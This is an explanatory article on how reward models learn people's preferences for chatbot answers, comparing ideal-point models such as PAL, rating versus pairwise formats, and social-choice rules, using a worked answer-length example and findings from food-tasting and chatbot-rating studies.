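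The gain almost disappeared when real people chose between summaries of Reddit posts. PAL predicted 59.3% of choices with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. A much larger personalised model reached 61.7%. On real choices between AI-generated pictures, PAL slightly outperformed a reward model that had required fine-tuning about a billion parameters, but Chen and colleagues note that one prototype was enough. The result therefore supports putting a small network on top of an existing model, but it isn't evidence for giving people different ideals.

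They blame the data, because raters who follow a strict rubric judge by the rubric's criteria instead of their own tastes. When different users labelled the same pair of pictures in the training set, they agreed 94% of the time. The explanation is plausible, but it means the 2024 experiments don't show whether ideal points help when ordinary users want different things.

### Tests on individual users

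*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tests PAL on people who wrote their own prompts, some from PRISM and others from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. It compares PAL with two other methods that learn from a user's earlier choices. Group Preference Optimization (GPO) trains a network to predict preferences from earlier ones, and Variational Preference Learning (VPL) summarises each user as a list of numbers.

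| Method | Chatbot Arena, 3 billion parameters | Chatbot Arena, 8 billion | PRISM, 3 billion | PRISM, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 53.9% | 56.7% | 55.3% | 56.5% |
| VPL | 56.7% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 60.6% | 56.7% | 56.8% | 54.2% |

PAL's lead on Chatbot Arena is uncertain because its margin of error was almost six percentage points. On PRISM, where the margin was under two points, VPL did better. All three methods scored closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to reliable prediction. The test was difficult because Ryan and colleagues deliberately kept pairs on which AI judges disagreed. Also, half of the Chatbot Arena users supplied seven pairs or fewer.

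PAL did worse still in *Personalized RewardBench*, a test by Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026). They used a language model to write two good answers to each of 2,830 questions, one that followed the user's wishes and one that ignored them. PAL picked the right answer 49% to 51% of the time, depending on the topic, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model was right 58% to 61% of the time. But PAL normally learns a user's weights from several choices, and the dataset had only one query per user, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt it. The result suggests that ideal-point models may do poorly when developers know little about their users, but it is weaker evidence against them when users have a long history.

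Learning the space causes problems too. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) divides the avoidable error of a single reward model into two parts. The first arises because the model's representation treats different responses as identical. The second, the "agreement cost", arises because people disagree in ways that no single score can fit. If a representation ignores length, for example, the model can't capture raters' disagreement about it. Adding length reduces the first kind of error but can increase the second. The paper also proves that training the representation and the reward together doesn't guarantee progress on either from one round to the next. PAL gives users separate ideals, which should reduce the agreement cost. But it trains the space and the ideals together, so developers can't assume that the resulting distances match human judgement.

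### When the average suits nobody

Suppose half of a chatbot's users want 100 words and the other half want 500. Although neither group asked for 300 words, that is the optimum of a reward model that averages the squared distances between a response's length and the lengths users want.

Consumer researchers usually look for groups of people first. Worch recommends clustering people and then choosing a reference ideal that suits the largest possible group. *Construction of an Ideal Map (IdMap) based on the ideal profiles* describes a way to search the range of products for areas that would satisfy as many consumers as possible. A chatbot developer has more freedom than a manufacturer, because a chatbot can give each group a different answer at little extra cost.

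PAL's prototypes serve a similar purpose, but mixing them can recreate the problem for a single person. Someone might like either a two-line answer or a complete guide and dislike anything in between. Equal weights on a "short" and a "long" prototype would give that person a medium-length ideal. New users with no history have the same problem, since Chen and colleagues suggest starting them at the average of everyone already in the data.

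The Ideal Profile Method can detect this because people state an ideal after each product, so a researcher can see whether the ideals cluster around one point or several. If a rater gives an ideal of 80 words after reading a summary and 600 after reading a guide, the developer should treat summaries and guides as separate categories. This works only if the ideals are stable. One conference paper, *Question on ipm*, set out to test, with 60 people and samples of lemon juice, whether a frame of reference makes ideals more stable and whether question order affects the answers.

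### Ideals beyond the tested range

Choices can't locate an ideal that lies far outside the candidate set. If the longest two answers have 400 and 600 words, everyone with an ideal above 500 ranks the answers from longest to shortest, so ideals of 520 and 5,000 words produce the same order. How consistently people choose might help separate the two, but only if the assumed curve is right at untested lengths. It is safer to add longer answers until some raters start choosing shorter ones.

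PAL also can't represent a user whose ideal point lies outside the range of its prototypes, because it models that point as a weighted average of them. With prototypes at 100 and 500 words, for example, it can't represent a user who wants 700. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding prototypes as new kinds of user appear.

Stated ideals can go beyond the tested range, which Worch lists as a reason to collect them. They can also describe something impossible, such as a 100-word answer that covers every safety warning in detail. Worch therefore advises against using the ideal directly as a recipe. When no response can match an ideal on every attribute, the optimum is a compromise, and the developer needs to know which attributes matter most.

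### Some attributes matter more than others

A weighted distance gives each attribute its own importance:

r(y) = −Σ wⱼ (xⱼ − aⱼ)²

xⱼ is the level of attribute j in the response, aⱼ is the ideal level and wⱼ is the weight. Suppose a user wants 200 words with a warmth of 7 out of 10. One answer has the right length but a warmth of only 4, and another has the right warmth but runs to 400 words. With length in hundreds of words, the first has a squared distance of 9 and the second a squared distance of 4, so the longer answer wins if the weights are equal. If length counts three times as much, the distances become 9 and 12, and the shorter answer wins. An answer with 200 words and a warmth of 7 would beat both under any positive weights. The weights matter only when people have to settle for less than their ideal.

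The skin creams show why equal weights can mislead. The women liked cream 17's appearance best but rated the cream close to average overall. They rated cream 2 highest overall, although they found its appearance about average and its texture during application below average. They liked its texture after application best. Eight creams aren't enough to estimate weights precisely, but texture after application seems to have mattered more than appearance.

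Researchers can learn weights from choices along with the ideals. They commonly use the Mahalanobis distance, which also allows attributes to interact. If an answer is both too long and too warm, its score can drop by more than the two faults would lower it separately. Chen and colleagues point out that this amounts to PAL with a linear f. Their neural network can learn more complicated patterns, but all users share it, so PAL cannot directly represent two people who want the same length when only one of them cares much about it.

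### Ideals that depend on the prompt

The version of PAL described so far can represent different ideal lengths for different topics, because f takes both the prompt and the response as input. It can map a 180-word answer about kettles and a 900-word answer about taxes to the same point. An ideal at that point then represents a preference for answers as long as the question needs.

Chen and colleagues also built a version in which the ideal itself depends on the prompt. In this version, each prototype is a function gₖ that turns a prompt into an ideal, and a user's ideal is still a weighted average:

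zᵢ(x) = Σ wᵢₖ gₖ(x)

The reward is the inner product of the vectors f(y) and zᵢ(x), which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. If both vectors have length one, the squared distance between them is 2 minus twice the inner product, so the response with the highest reward is also the nearest to the ideal.

In this version, each user's reward is also a mixture of K reward functions that everyone shares, because the inner product with a weighted average equals the weighted average of the inner products. *LoRe* (2025) treats this version as a special case of a broader family of such mixtures. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) presents a related model that also adapts shared features to each person but doesn't measure the distance to an ideal point. These models are more flexible, but they can lose the ideal point's advantage for attributes like length,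 which is that it specifies a best amount. Without the fixed vector length, the inner product keeps rising as f(y) grows in the direction of zᵢ(x), so any interior optimum has to come from the learned features.

The optimum of existing reward models often doesn't shift even when the prompt makes the user's wishes clear. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four answers to each of 1,097 requests, varying in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. They then rewrote each request so that one of the four became the right choice. For example, a short, formal definition of armed robbery suited a prompt that asked for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one suited a prompt that asked for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

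The best of 24 reward models gave the right answer the highest score 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Language models wrote the prompts and answers, and people checked only a fifth of the instances, so some failures may be due to poor matches between prompts and answers. But the prompt described the kind of answer the user wanted, so the reward models didn't have to infer the user's ideal from past choices.

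## How far apart can the optima be for one group of people?

Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot how to descale a kettle. Sixty would like about 200 words and forty would like about 600. If x is the length of the answer in hundreds of words, they rate it on the nine-point liking scale as follows:

- sixty short-answer readers: 9 − 0.1(x − 2)²
- forty long-answer readers: 9 − 0.4(x − 6)²

Every reader gives a 9 to an answer of their ideal length, but as the length moves away from that ideal, long-answer readers' ratings fall four times as fast as short-answer readers'. An answer that misses the ideal by 200 words gets 8.6 from a short-answer reader and 7.4 from a long-answer reader. Both groups call a length "about right" if it is within 100 words of their ideal.

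These imaginary readers answer every question honestly, and their tastes don't change. Any difference between the optima must therefore come from the question or from how a reward model combines the answers.

### One optimum for each question

If the developer asks for overall liking, the mean rating at length x is

9 − 0.06(x − 2)² − 0.16(x − 6)²

where 0.06 is 60% of 0.1 and 0.16 is 40% of 0.4. The slope of this curve is −0.12(x − 2) − 0.32(x − 6), which is zero at x = 2.16/0.44, or about 4.91. The optimum is therefore 491 words, with a mean liking of 8.30.

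If the developer asks people for their ideal lengths, the mean answer is 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 600 = 360 words. This is also the optimum of a reward model that averages the squared distances from everyone's ideal.

Just-about-right judgements divide the lengths into five ranges:

| Words | Too short | About right | Too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 to 300 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Between 300 and 500 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
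| 500 to 700 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Over 700 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

"About right" is most common at lengths from 100 to 300 words, and the labels don't favor any length within that range. "Too long" overtakes "too short" at 300 words. If a reward model codes the labels as −1, 0 and 1 and averages them before measuring the distance from zero, its best average is 0.2, which occurs at every length between 300 and 500 words, where nobody is satisfied.

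For pairwise preferences, suppose first that people always choose the answer they like more. With equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their average win rate, so we only need to count wins. Here are the results for two candidate sets:

| First set | Average win rate | Second set | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 60% | 200 words | 60% |
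| 300 words | 55% | 400 words | 60% |
| 400 words | 50% | 600 words | 70% |
| 500 words | 45% | 700 words | 45% |
| 600 words | 40% | 800 words | 15% |

In the first set, the sixty always vote for the shorter answer and the forty for the longer one, so the 200-word answer wins. In the second set, the 600-word answer wins because everyone prefers it to the 700-word and 800-word answers, even though the 200-word answer still beats it by 60 votes to 40.

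The next table compares all these optima:

| Feedback and rule | Optimum in words | Mean liking | Liking, sixty short-answer readers | Liking, forty long-answer readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean liking | 491 | 8.30 | 8.15 | 8.52 |
| Mean stated ideal | 360 | 7.92 | 8.74 | 6.70 |
| Most "about right" labels | 100–300 | 6.44 at 200 | 9.00 | 2.60 |
| "Too long" overtakes "too short" | 300 | 7.50 | 8.90 | 5.40 |
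| Pairwise, first set | 200 | 6.44 | 9.00 | 2.60 |
| Pairwise, second set | 600 | 8.04 | 7.40 | 9.00 |

The longest optimal response is three times as long as the shortest. Mean liking varies by less than two points, but for readers who prefer long answers it ranges from 2.6 to 9.

At 491 words, nobody calls the answer "about right", although both groups rate it above 8. Adding nine words would bring it within 100 words of the long-answer readers' ideal, so forty people would call it about right, but mean liking would hardly change.

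### What noise does to the pairwise optimum

The noise-free calculation assumes that a short-answer reader always picks 200 words over 300, although the two ratings differ by only 0.1. Real people would sometimes choose the other answer. Suppose each person picks answer y over answer y′ with probability σ(s × difference in liking), where a smaller s means noisier choices:

| s | Chance of picking an answer liked one point more | Optimum, first set | Optimum, second set |
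|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 500 | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | 88% | 400 | 600 |
| 5 | 99% | 300 | 600 |
| No noise | 100% | 200 | 600 |

As choices become noisier, the optimum moves to the candidate with the highest mean liking, which is 500 words in the first set and 400 in the second. The reason is that the logistic function is almost a straight line near zero:

σ(s × d) ≈ 1/2 + s × d/4

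If the difference in how much someone likes two answers doubles, the chance of choosing the preferred one is then about twice as far above 50%. Averaged over many people, win rates therefore add up these differences in liking. Gölz and colleagues trace the idea to a simpler voting model from 2011, in which each person votes for an option with a probability equal to its value to that person, so the expected number of votes for an option is its total value. Ordinary comparisons lack this property because the logistic curve bends, which matters more as choices become more consistent.

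The 200-word answer wins in the first set only if raters are remarkably consistent. Short-answer readers would have to pick it over the 300-word answer at least about 83% of the time, even though the two differ by only 0.1 points. At the noise levels in the table, a compromise between the two ideals wins.

However, more noise means that a developer needs more comparisons. At s = 0.1, the 500-word answer leads the 400-word answer by only about half a percentage point in average win rate, so detecting the difference would take a very large number of comparisons. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proves a related result for a method based on Nash learning. With unlimited data, the largest possible loss of average benefit disappears as s approaches zero. But the part of the bound that comes from limited data is divided by s, so halving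 s requires roughly four times as many comparisons for the same precision.

### Which assumption produces each gap?

**Unequal strength of feeling** separates 491 from 360 words. The highest mean liking is at a weighted average of the ideals, in which each group's weight is its share of readers times the steepness of its curve. The forty long-answer readers therefore have 0.16/0.22, or 73%, of the weight. In general, for curves of this shape,

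best length for mean liking − mean ideal = covariance of steepness and ideal / mean steepness

In the example, the optima are about 131 words apart (0.288/0.22 = 1.31, in hundreds of words). If both groups' curves were equally steep, the covariance would be zero and both optima would be 360 words. The optima would also be equal if steepness varied between people but wasn't correlated with the length they want.

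Changing the long-answer readers' 0.4 to 0.1 would leave every noise-free vote the same, because nobody's order of preference would change. No method that uses only those votes could detect that the best length for mean liking had moved by 131 words. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves a general version of this for trade-offs between prompts. Two people can agree about which response is better for every prompt and still disagree about which prompts matter most, so comparisons alone can't always identify the policy each would prefer. The paper considers asking people how much they would pay to replace one response with another, which would show how strong their preferences are if money were worth the same to everyone.

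The mean is 360 words, while the majority's ideal is 200, because the people fall into two separate groups. The mean depends on the size of the minority and how far its ideal is from the majority's. The majority's favourite doesn't change until the minority becomes the majority. If all 100 people wanted 200 words, the highest mean liking, the mean ideal and the winner in both candidate sets would all be 200 words, but people would still label anything from 100 to 300 words just about right.

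The crossover is at 300 words because of how wide a range of lengths people call "about right". If they tolerated only a 50-word difference, "too long" would overtake "too short" at 250 words, and with no tolerance it would do so at 200. With a tolerance of 200 words, the two acceptable ranges would meet at 400, and all 100 people would call that length about right. A developer could therefore double the apparent optimum by changing the question from "is this exactly the right length?" to "is this roughly the right length?"

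In noise-free comparisons, the winning length depends on the candidate set. With candidates of 200, 400 and 600 words, the 200-word answer wins. Adding a 700-word answer produces a tie between the 200-word and 600-word answers, and adding an 800-word answer puts the 600-word answer ahead.

Adding a near-copy of an answer can have the same effect. Suppose the only candidates are 200 and 600 words, so the short answer wins 60–40, and then a 610-word version of the long answer is added. If all 100 people notice the difference and prefer 600 to 610, the 600-word answer has an average win rate of 70% and comes first. If they choose between the two long versions at random, its average is 45% and the 200-word answer still comes first. The 600-word answer comes first only if it beats the 610-word version more than 80% of the time.

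Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that near-copies are common because language models tend to produce many wordings of the same few answers. Exact duplicates are easy to remove, but paraphrases and slightly longer versions are harder to detect. How often each kind of answer appears then depends partly on how the developer sampled and filtered the responses.

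How a developer cleans the labels can also change the optimum. According to Halpern and colleagues, many projects collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. A reward model trained on those labels ranks each answer by how many others it beats in a majority vote, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. In both candidate sets, the 200-word answer beats all four others, so discarding the minority votes would move the second set's optimum from 600 words to 200.

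### When would all the questions give the same answer?

In the simplest case, people's ideals form a single symmetrical hump, everyone's liking falls at the same rate on both sides of their ideal, and everyone has the same tolerance. The centre of the hump is then the mean ideal, and it has the highest mean liking. It also gets the most "about right" labels, with equal numbers of complaints in each direction. It wins noise-free comparisons too, if it is in the candidate set and the other candidates lie evenly on either side.

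The optima can differ even when people's ideals are spread symmetrically. If half the group wanted 200 words and half wanted 600, equally strongly, the mean ideal and the highest mean liking would both be at 400 words, a length nobody would call "about right".

As the discussion of pairwise preference explained, comparisons also rank answers by average benefit if disagreement adds the same kind of variation to every answer. The kettle readers are far from meeting this condition. They rate a 200-word answer 9 and 2.6, but a 491-word answer 8.15 and 8.52.

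Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted scores can rank two answers in the wrong order even when the majority prefers the answer with the higher mean liking in every pair. A developer who wants to know whether the formats agree therefore has to collect some liking ratings or ideals as well as votes.

### Whose dissatisfaction counts?

More data would let us estimate each of these optima more precisely, but it wouldn't bring them closer together. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences contains a rule for collective decisions, whether or not the developer chose it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats several aims as different objectives over the same set of outcomes, including the greatest total benefit, resistance to strategic voting and a limit on harm.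 Choosing among the kettle answers is likewise partly a moral judgement.

The case for 491 words is that it takes account of how much each person minds. Compared with the 200-word answer, it lowers each short-answer reader's liking by 0.85 points and raises each long-answer reader's by 5.92. Most people would think that a good trade-off if the long-answer readers were beginners who couldn't follow the short version. The case would be weaker if they were just quick to give low scores. The 0.4 in their liking curve could fit either explanation, so the developer has to decide whether a point of liking means the same for everyone.

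Averaging also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Pairwise votes limit the weight of strong opinions. This limit hurt the minority in the Pell Grant example, but Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Using the mean ideal of 360 words avoids comparing how strongly readers feel. A one-word change in any reader's ideal moves the mean by the same amount, even if that reader writes angry reviews. The mean is a reasonable rule if the developer distrusts the liking scores, but readers can manipulate it too. If the forty long-answer readers claimed an ideal of 1,200 words, the mean would rise to 600, which is exactly what they want.

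The median is harder to manipulate. In the example it is 200 words, and the forty can't move it by claiming larger ideals. In 1907 Francis Galton, a Victorian statistician, argued for using the median when a jury sets damages or a committee chooses the size of a grant. According to *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, he started from the premise that every voter should have equal authority. *Statistical Investigations*, a chapter of the same biography, quotes his complaint that the average gives "a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". He recommended the middle figure because a majority would reject any other as too high or too low.

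Galton's argument works well when people are estimating the same quantity and some of them are far off. The long-answer readers have a different need from the short-answer readers, not a mistaken estimate of the same one, and they rate the 200-word answer 2.6.

A developer might instead choose the length that the most people call about right. This makes sense if a near miss is worthless, for example because readers close any answer outside their acceptable range. But it ignores how far an answer falls outside that range. As the length increases from 200 to 300 words, the number of satisfied people stays at sixty, while the long-answer readers' liking rises from 2.6 to 5.4. Choosing the crossover point at 300 words partly accounts for the size of each miss, because it minimises the total number of words by which answers fall outside people's acceptable ranges.

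The strongest argument for pairwise votes is that everyone gets an equal say and answers a simple question. Halpern and colleagues add that ranking by average win rate usually favours widely acceptable answers over divisive ones, although critics complain that this rewards blandness. In the kettle example's first candidate set, however, the most divisive answer available wins under noise-free voting, because the two groups rank the candidates in exactly opposite orders. The 600-word result is even harder to defend as a principle, since it depends on including two long answers that nobody would choose. Its mean liking happens to be higher than that of the 200-word result, but a different pair of extra candidates could have helped a worse answer.

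Some developers may care most about the least satisfied group. That group's rating is highest at about 467 words, where the two curves cross and both groups rate the answer 8.29. Less strictly, a developer could require a rating of at least 8 from both groups, which allows any length from 442 to 516 words. The 491-word answer, which maximises mean liking, falls within this range. This compromise is possible because the short-answer readers don't mind extra text very much. If their curve were as steep as the other group's, the best equal rating would fall to 7.4, at 400 words.

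### Giving each group its own answer

Under all these rules, everyone gets the same answer. If the chatbot could identify each person's group, it could give 200 words to the sixty and 600 words to the forty, and mean liking would rise from 8.30 to 9. It would still do better than the 491-word answer if it identified a little over 80% of readers correctly and made mistakes equally often in both groups.

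Brodkey and colleagues tested this approach with ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people. They turned the ratings into one simulated, noise-free comparison per person and trained policies that chose which coffee to serve. One policy could use information about six overlapping groups, including groups defined by age, gender and coffee expertise. The researchers then compared each group's average benefit with the best it could have had from a single fixed policy. A ratio of 1 means no loss, and these are the average ratios for whichever group did worst:

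| Method | Ratio for the worst-off group |
|---|---|
| Policy that uses group information | 1.08 |
| Equal chance of each coffee | 1.12 |
| Nash learning for the whole population | 1.28 |

Nash learning raised the average for the whole population compared with serving the coffees at random, but lowered it for several groups. This is the same conflict as in the kettle example, but with people's real tastes. The evidence is limited because the researchers simulated the comparisons and chose the groups after looking at part of the data. Their test on chatbot answers is even weaker evidence, because Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied the ratings by imitating sixteen kinds of reader. In that test, the group-based policy had a ratio of 1.07 and Nash learning had a ratio of 1.36.

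Without information about the reader, a chatbot can still vary its answers at random. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that a policy can't express a lack of consensus if it always gives the top-scoring response, and proposes policies that reflect the sizes of the groups. For the kettle readers, such a policy could give the 200-word answer 60% of the time and the 600-word answer 40%. Each group would sometimes get its ideal, but 48% of people would get the answer meant for the other group, and mean liking would be only 7.08.

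## What happens when the same people answer in more than one format?

Real people are less consistent than the kettle readers in the previous section, who never contradicted themselves. Someone might call a lemonade too sweet and still prefer it to a less sweet one. To find out how much these inconsistencies matter, researchers have to collect judgements of the same products, or the same chatbot responses, in at least two formats.

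Researchers can put both questions to the same people, or divide people at random and give each group one question. Asking the same people shows whether an individual's answers conflict, but the first answer may influence the second. Guinard and colleagues used separate groups of olive-oil tasters because they thought that even randomizing the order of the questions wouldn't fully solve this problem. With separate groups, though, researchers can compare only averages. Most of the food studies below used separate groups, while the studies of language models put several questions to the same raters.

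### Is the "about right" recipe the one people like best?

The best option often differs between formats. *Goldilocks would approve*, an article for market researchers by Popper and Kroll, describes a 1998 experiment by Epler, Chambers and Kemp with five lemonades that differed in added sugar. Consumers rated the sweetness on a just-about-right scale or rated how much they liked the lemonade. The optimum on the first scale was the sugar level with an average rating closest to "just right", and the optimum on the second was the level with the highest average liking. The article also reports a 1995 study of a fruit drink, which Popper led.

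*Food Quality and Preference* published a more elaborate comparison, *Maximizing overall liking results in a superior product to minimizing deviations* (2015). The researchers mixed coffee extract, milk, sugar and water into 20 different drinks. They assigned 388 people at random to three groups, and each person tasted four drinks. These are the results of all three experiments:

| Product | Best recipe by just-about-right or ideal ratings | Best recipe by liking | Winner of a later preference test |
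|---|---|---|---|
| Lemonade | About 9.5% sugar | About 10.5% sugar | The liking recipe |
| Fruit drink | 20% less aspartame than the liking recipe | – | – |
| Coffee-flavoured milk | More coffee, less milk and sugar | Weaker, milkier and sweeter | The liking recipe |

In the lemonade vote, a separate group of consumers preferred 10.5% sugar to 9.5%, which is hard to explain if everyone reported their ideal accurately. If 9.5% really were the middle ideal, half the people would want that much sugar or less. All of them would prefer 9.5% to 10.5%, because the sweeter lemonade is further past their ideal. The 10.5% lemonade could then tie at best, which is why Galton recommended the middle figure to committees.

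Some people may therefore have called a lemonade too sweet while enjoying it. But the researchers averaged the just-about-right ratings, so a few people who answered "much too sweet" could instead have pulled that optimum below the middle ideal. Also, different people gave the ratings and voted.

The coffee-milk researchers avoided one of these problems by adding up how far each drink was from the ideal in sweetness, milk flavour, thickness and coffee flavour, regardless of direction, so "too much" and "too little" couldn't cancel out. The gap remained, and they concluded that people sincerely believe they want "dark, rich, hearty" coffee but are mistaken.

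That may be right, but the total weighted all four attributes equally, which can mislead, as it did with the skin creams. A fairer test would estimate the weights from some tasters' liking scores and then use other tasters' ideals to choose the recipe.

The formats don't always disagree. Popper and Kroll mention one comparison in which the product rated just right on every attribute wasn't the best-liked, though people still found it acceptable, and another in which the two formats gave similar results. So the direction and size of the gap probably depend on the product.

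Answers also depend on an attribute's reputation. Epler and colleagues suggested that people call a drink too sweet because they think sugar is bad for them, even if they like the taste. A later study compared people who were more and less concerned about healthy eating, but its results were inconclusive. Popper and Kroll likewise expect many people to say that an orange juice has too little fresh orange flavour whatever the recipe, and that a coffee is too bitter even when some bitterness makes them like it more. If people think concise answers are better, they might call a chatbot's answer too long even when they like its length.

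A just-about-right scale can also fail to identify a single best level. *Impact of beverage temperature on consumer preferences for black coffee* analyses 3,186 tastings at different temperatures. The share of "just about right" answers stayed around 65% at the lower temperatures. It began to fall steadily only above 64 °C and remained above half until 71 °C, when 60% of answers were "too hot". A café could use these answers to rule out serving coffee at 71 °C, but they would be little help in choosing between the cooler temperatures. The kettle readers' labels had the same limitation for lengths between 100 and 300 words.

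### Does one question change the answer to the next?

In a 2004 experiment that Popper and Kroll describe, people tasted four dairy desserts. Some rated only their overall liking, while others also answered just-about-right questions about attributes such as sweetness, thickness and flavour. The groups gave different liking scores to the same desserts. Asking people to rate the intensity of those attributes didn't have the same effect.

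Popper and Kroll think the just-about-right questions make people compare a product with an ideal and so look for reasons to like or dislike it, while intensity questions may not. Their explanation fits earlier research by Wilson and Schooler, who found that asking people for reasons could change what they chose.

This makes it harder to interpret correlations between formats. In *AI-driven prediction of consumer liking of coffee from sensory data*, consumers rated both how much they liked a coffee and whether its flavour intensity was adequate. The further they rated the intensity from adequate, the less they liked the coffee. The rank correlation was −0.45, so the two sets of ranks shared about a fifth of their variation. Some of this link could arise because people who dislike a coffee look for faults in it.

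The coffee data also support separate weights for "too much" and "too little". Liking differed significantly between coffees with too much flavour and coffees with too little, but it was almost identical for coffees with too much acidity and coffees with too little. A reward model that penalised both directions equally would therefore suit acidity better than flavour intensity.

Developers who want both kinds of judgement can ask for overall liking first so that the other questions don't influence it, but raters who judge many responses soon learn which questions are coming. It is safer to have some raters score only overall liking and check whether their scores differ from everyone else's. Kamoda and colleagues' ratings of chatbot answers, for example, had no such comparison group.

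### Ratings and choices for the same chatbot responses

The best direct comparison for language models comes from NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which released pairwise preferences that raters had given alongside the HelpSteer2 ratings. Each rater saw a prompt with two responses, rated both on the five attributes, and then chose between them on a six-level scale, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other. Raters could also say that neither response was valid, but they couldn't declare a tie.

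The two formats mostly agreed. The overall preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, raters consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. A five-level scale evidently hides differences that people can see when they compare responses directly. This may be why Wang and colleagues got relatively poor results in early experiments when they turned ratings into preference pairs, as some other developers have done.

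The high correlation may partly reflect raters' wish to be consistent. They always rated both responses before choosing between them, so someone who had just given one response a 4 and the other a 2 would have found it awkward to choose the second. Having half of the raters choose first would have tested this.

Before training, Wang and colleagues removed the least certain comparisons. For each pair of responses, they kept the three most similar judgements, then discarded the pair if even those were far apart (10% of pairs) or averaged to no preference (22%). This left 7,118 pairs and raised agreement between raters from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. The filtering probably produced cleaner training data, but it also removed close comparisons, where a rating and a choice are most likely to favour different responses.

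They then trained reward models on each format, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Some of the preference models used only the direction of a choice. Others used its strength m, which was 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". One way to use the strength is to require a score gap that grows with m, as Meta did for Llama 2. Wang and colleagues proposed another:

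loss = −m log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

This is the Bradley–Terry loss multiplied by m, so a "much better" pair counts as much as three "slightly better" pairs. It makes the model pay more attention to strong preferences without fixing how far apart the scores should be. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, with two of its four categories:

| Training data and method | Overall | Good against great chat answers | Reasoning |
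|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% | 84.2% | 95.8% |
| Preferences, direction only | 91.5% | 80.3% | 97.9% |
| Preferences, gap grows with m | 91.5% | 78.5% | 94.8% |
| Preferences, loss multiplied by m | 92.7% | 83.5% | 96.0% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences with loss multiplied by m | 93.7% | 85.7% | 96.7% |

These results are from 2024, and the absolute scores matter less now than the differences between rows. The best preference-only model came within 0.3 points of the helpfulness model. With 2,985 test cases, a score near 93% has a standard error of about half a point, so we can't say which model is better. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format hardly matters if training uses all the information in the labels. Combining the formats helped a little more, and then adjusting the combined model's weights raised its score to 94.1%.

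That conclusion applies to telling better responses from worse ones. RewardBench tests whether a reward model scores the better of two existing responses higher, so it can't show whether models trained on different formats would score the same response highest overall. Two models could both score the 180-word kettle answer above a 20-word one, even if one model would score a 300-word answer highest and the other a 600-word answer. To detect that difference, Wang and colleagues would have had to score versions of the same answer at many lengths.

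Combining the formats improved how the model ordered responses but made its scores harder to interpret. The helpfulness model's scores usually stayed between 0 and 4, where each level had a meaning for the raters, such as "mostly helpful". After preference training and the final adjustment, the combined model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.65, so a developer could no longer read them that way. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend rating-based models for filtering training data by an absolute standard, and preference-based models for reinforcement learning.

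The raters also gave reasons for their choices. A model trained to write a reason before naming the better response reached 88.1%, while one trained only to name the better response reached 90.0%. The dataset was small, and more structured reasons might work better than the free-form ones these raters wrote. Still, the result suggests that adding people's explanations won't automatically improve a reward model.

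### What people say matters, and what they reward

PRISM participants judged chatbot replies by their own standards, whereas HelpSteer2 raters followed a company's guidelines. In late 2023, the PRISM participants first completed a survey, rating from 0 to 100 how important various qualities of AI responses were to them. Each then held up to seven conversations. Up to four language models answered the opening prompt of each conversation, and the participant rated every answer.

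*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses this dataset to compare what people said was important with what they rewarded, covering 1,396 people and 29,347 responses from 21 models. It examines seven qualities: factuality, helpfulness, fluency, safety, creativity, variety of viewpoints and fit with the person's own values. Most people rated nearly all of them as important, with averages of 90 for helpfulness and 89 for factuality, so the paper looks at which qualities each person rated above their own average.

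If people know what they want, someone who puts variety of viewpoints first should reward it more than other people do. To test this, Chen and colleagues needed a measure of each quality, and they tried three. They counted relevant features of the text, such as phrases that introduce another viewpoint. They combined twelve text features into a score that predicted how people perceived each quality. And they took other participants' average opinion of the language model that had written the response. With all three measures in one analysis, the results were:

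| Measure of the quality | Extra reward from people who gave the quality a higher priority |
|---|---|
| Text feature chosen to match it | 0.00 |
| Combination of twelve text features | 0.33 |
| Other people's opinion of the model | 0.85 |

The figures are in rating points, for an increase of one standard deviation in both the priority and the quality. Only the results for the combination and the opinions would be unlikely to arise by chance. People's priorities were therefore somewhat related to their ratings, but even 0.85 points is small when ratings within a conversation typically spanned 52 points.

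Most of the text features were poor measures, so the zero in the top row doesn't prove that people lack self-knowledge. Chen and colleagues measured factuality by counting numbers and capitalised words, but this count had almost no relationship with how factual people found a response. The safety measure, which relied on caution phrases, had the same problem. A developer who rewarded those phrases because users say they care about safety would be rewarding something that users don't perceive as safety.

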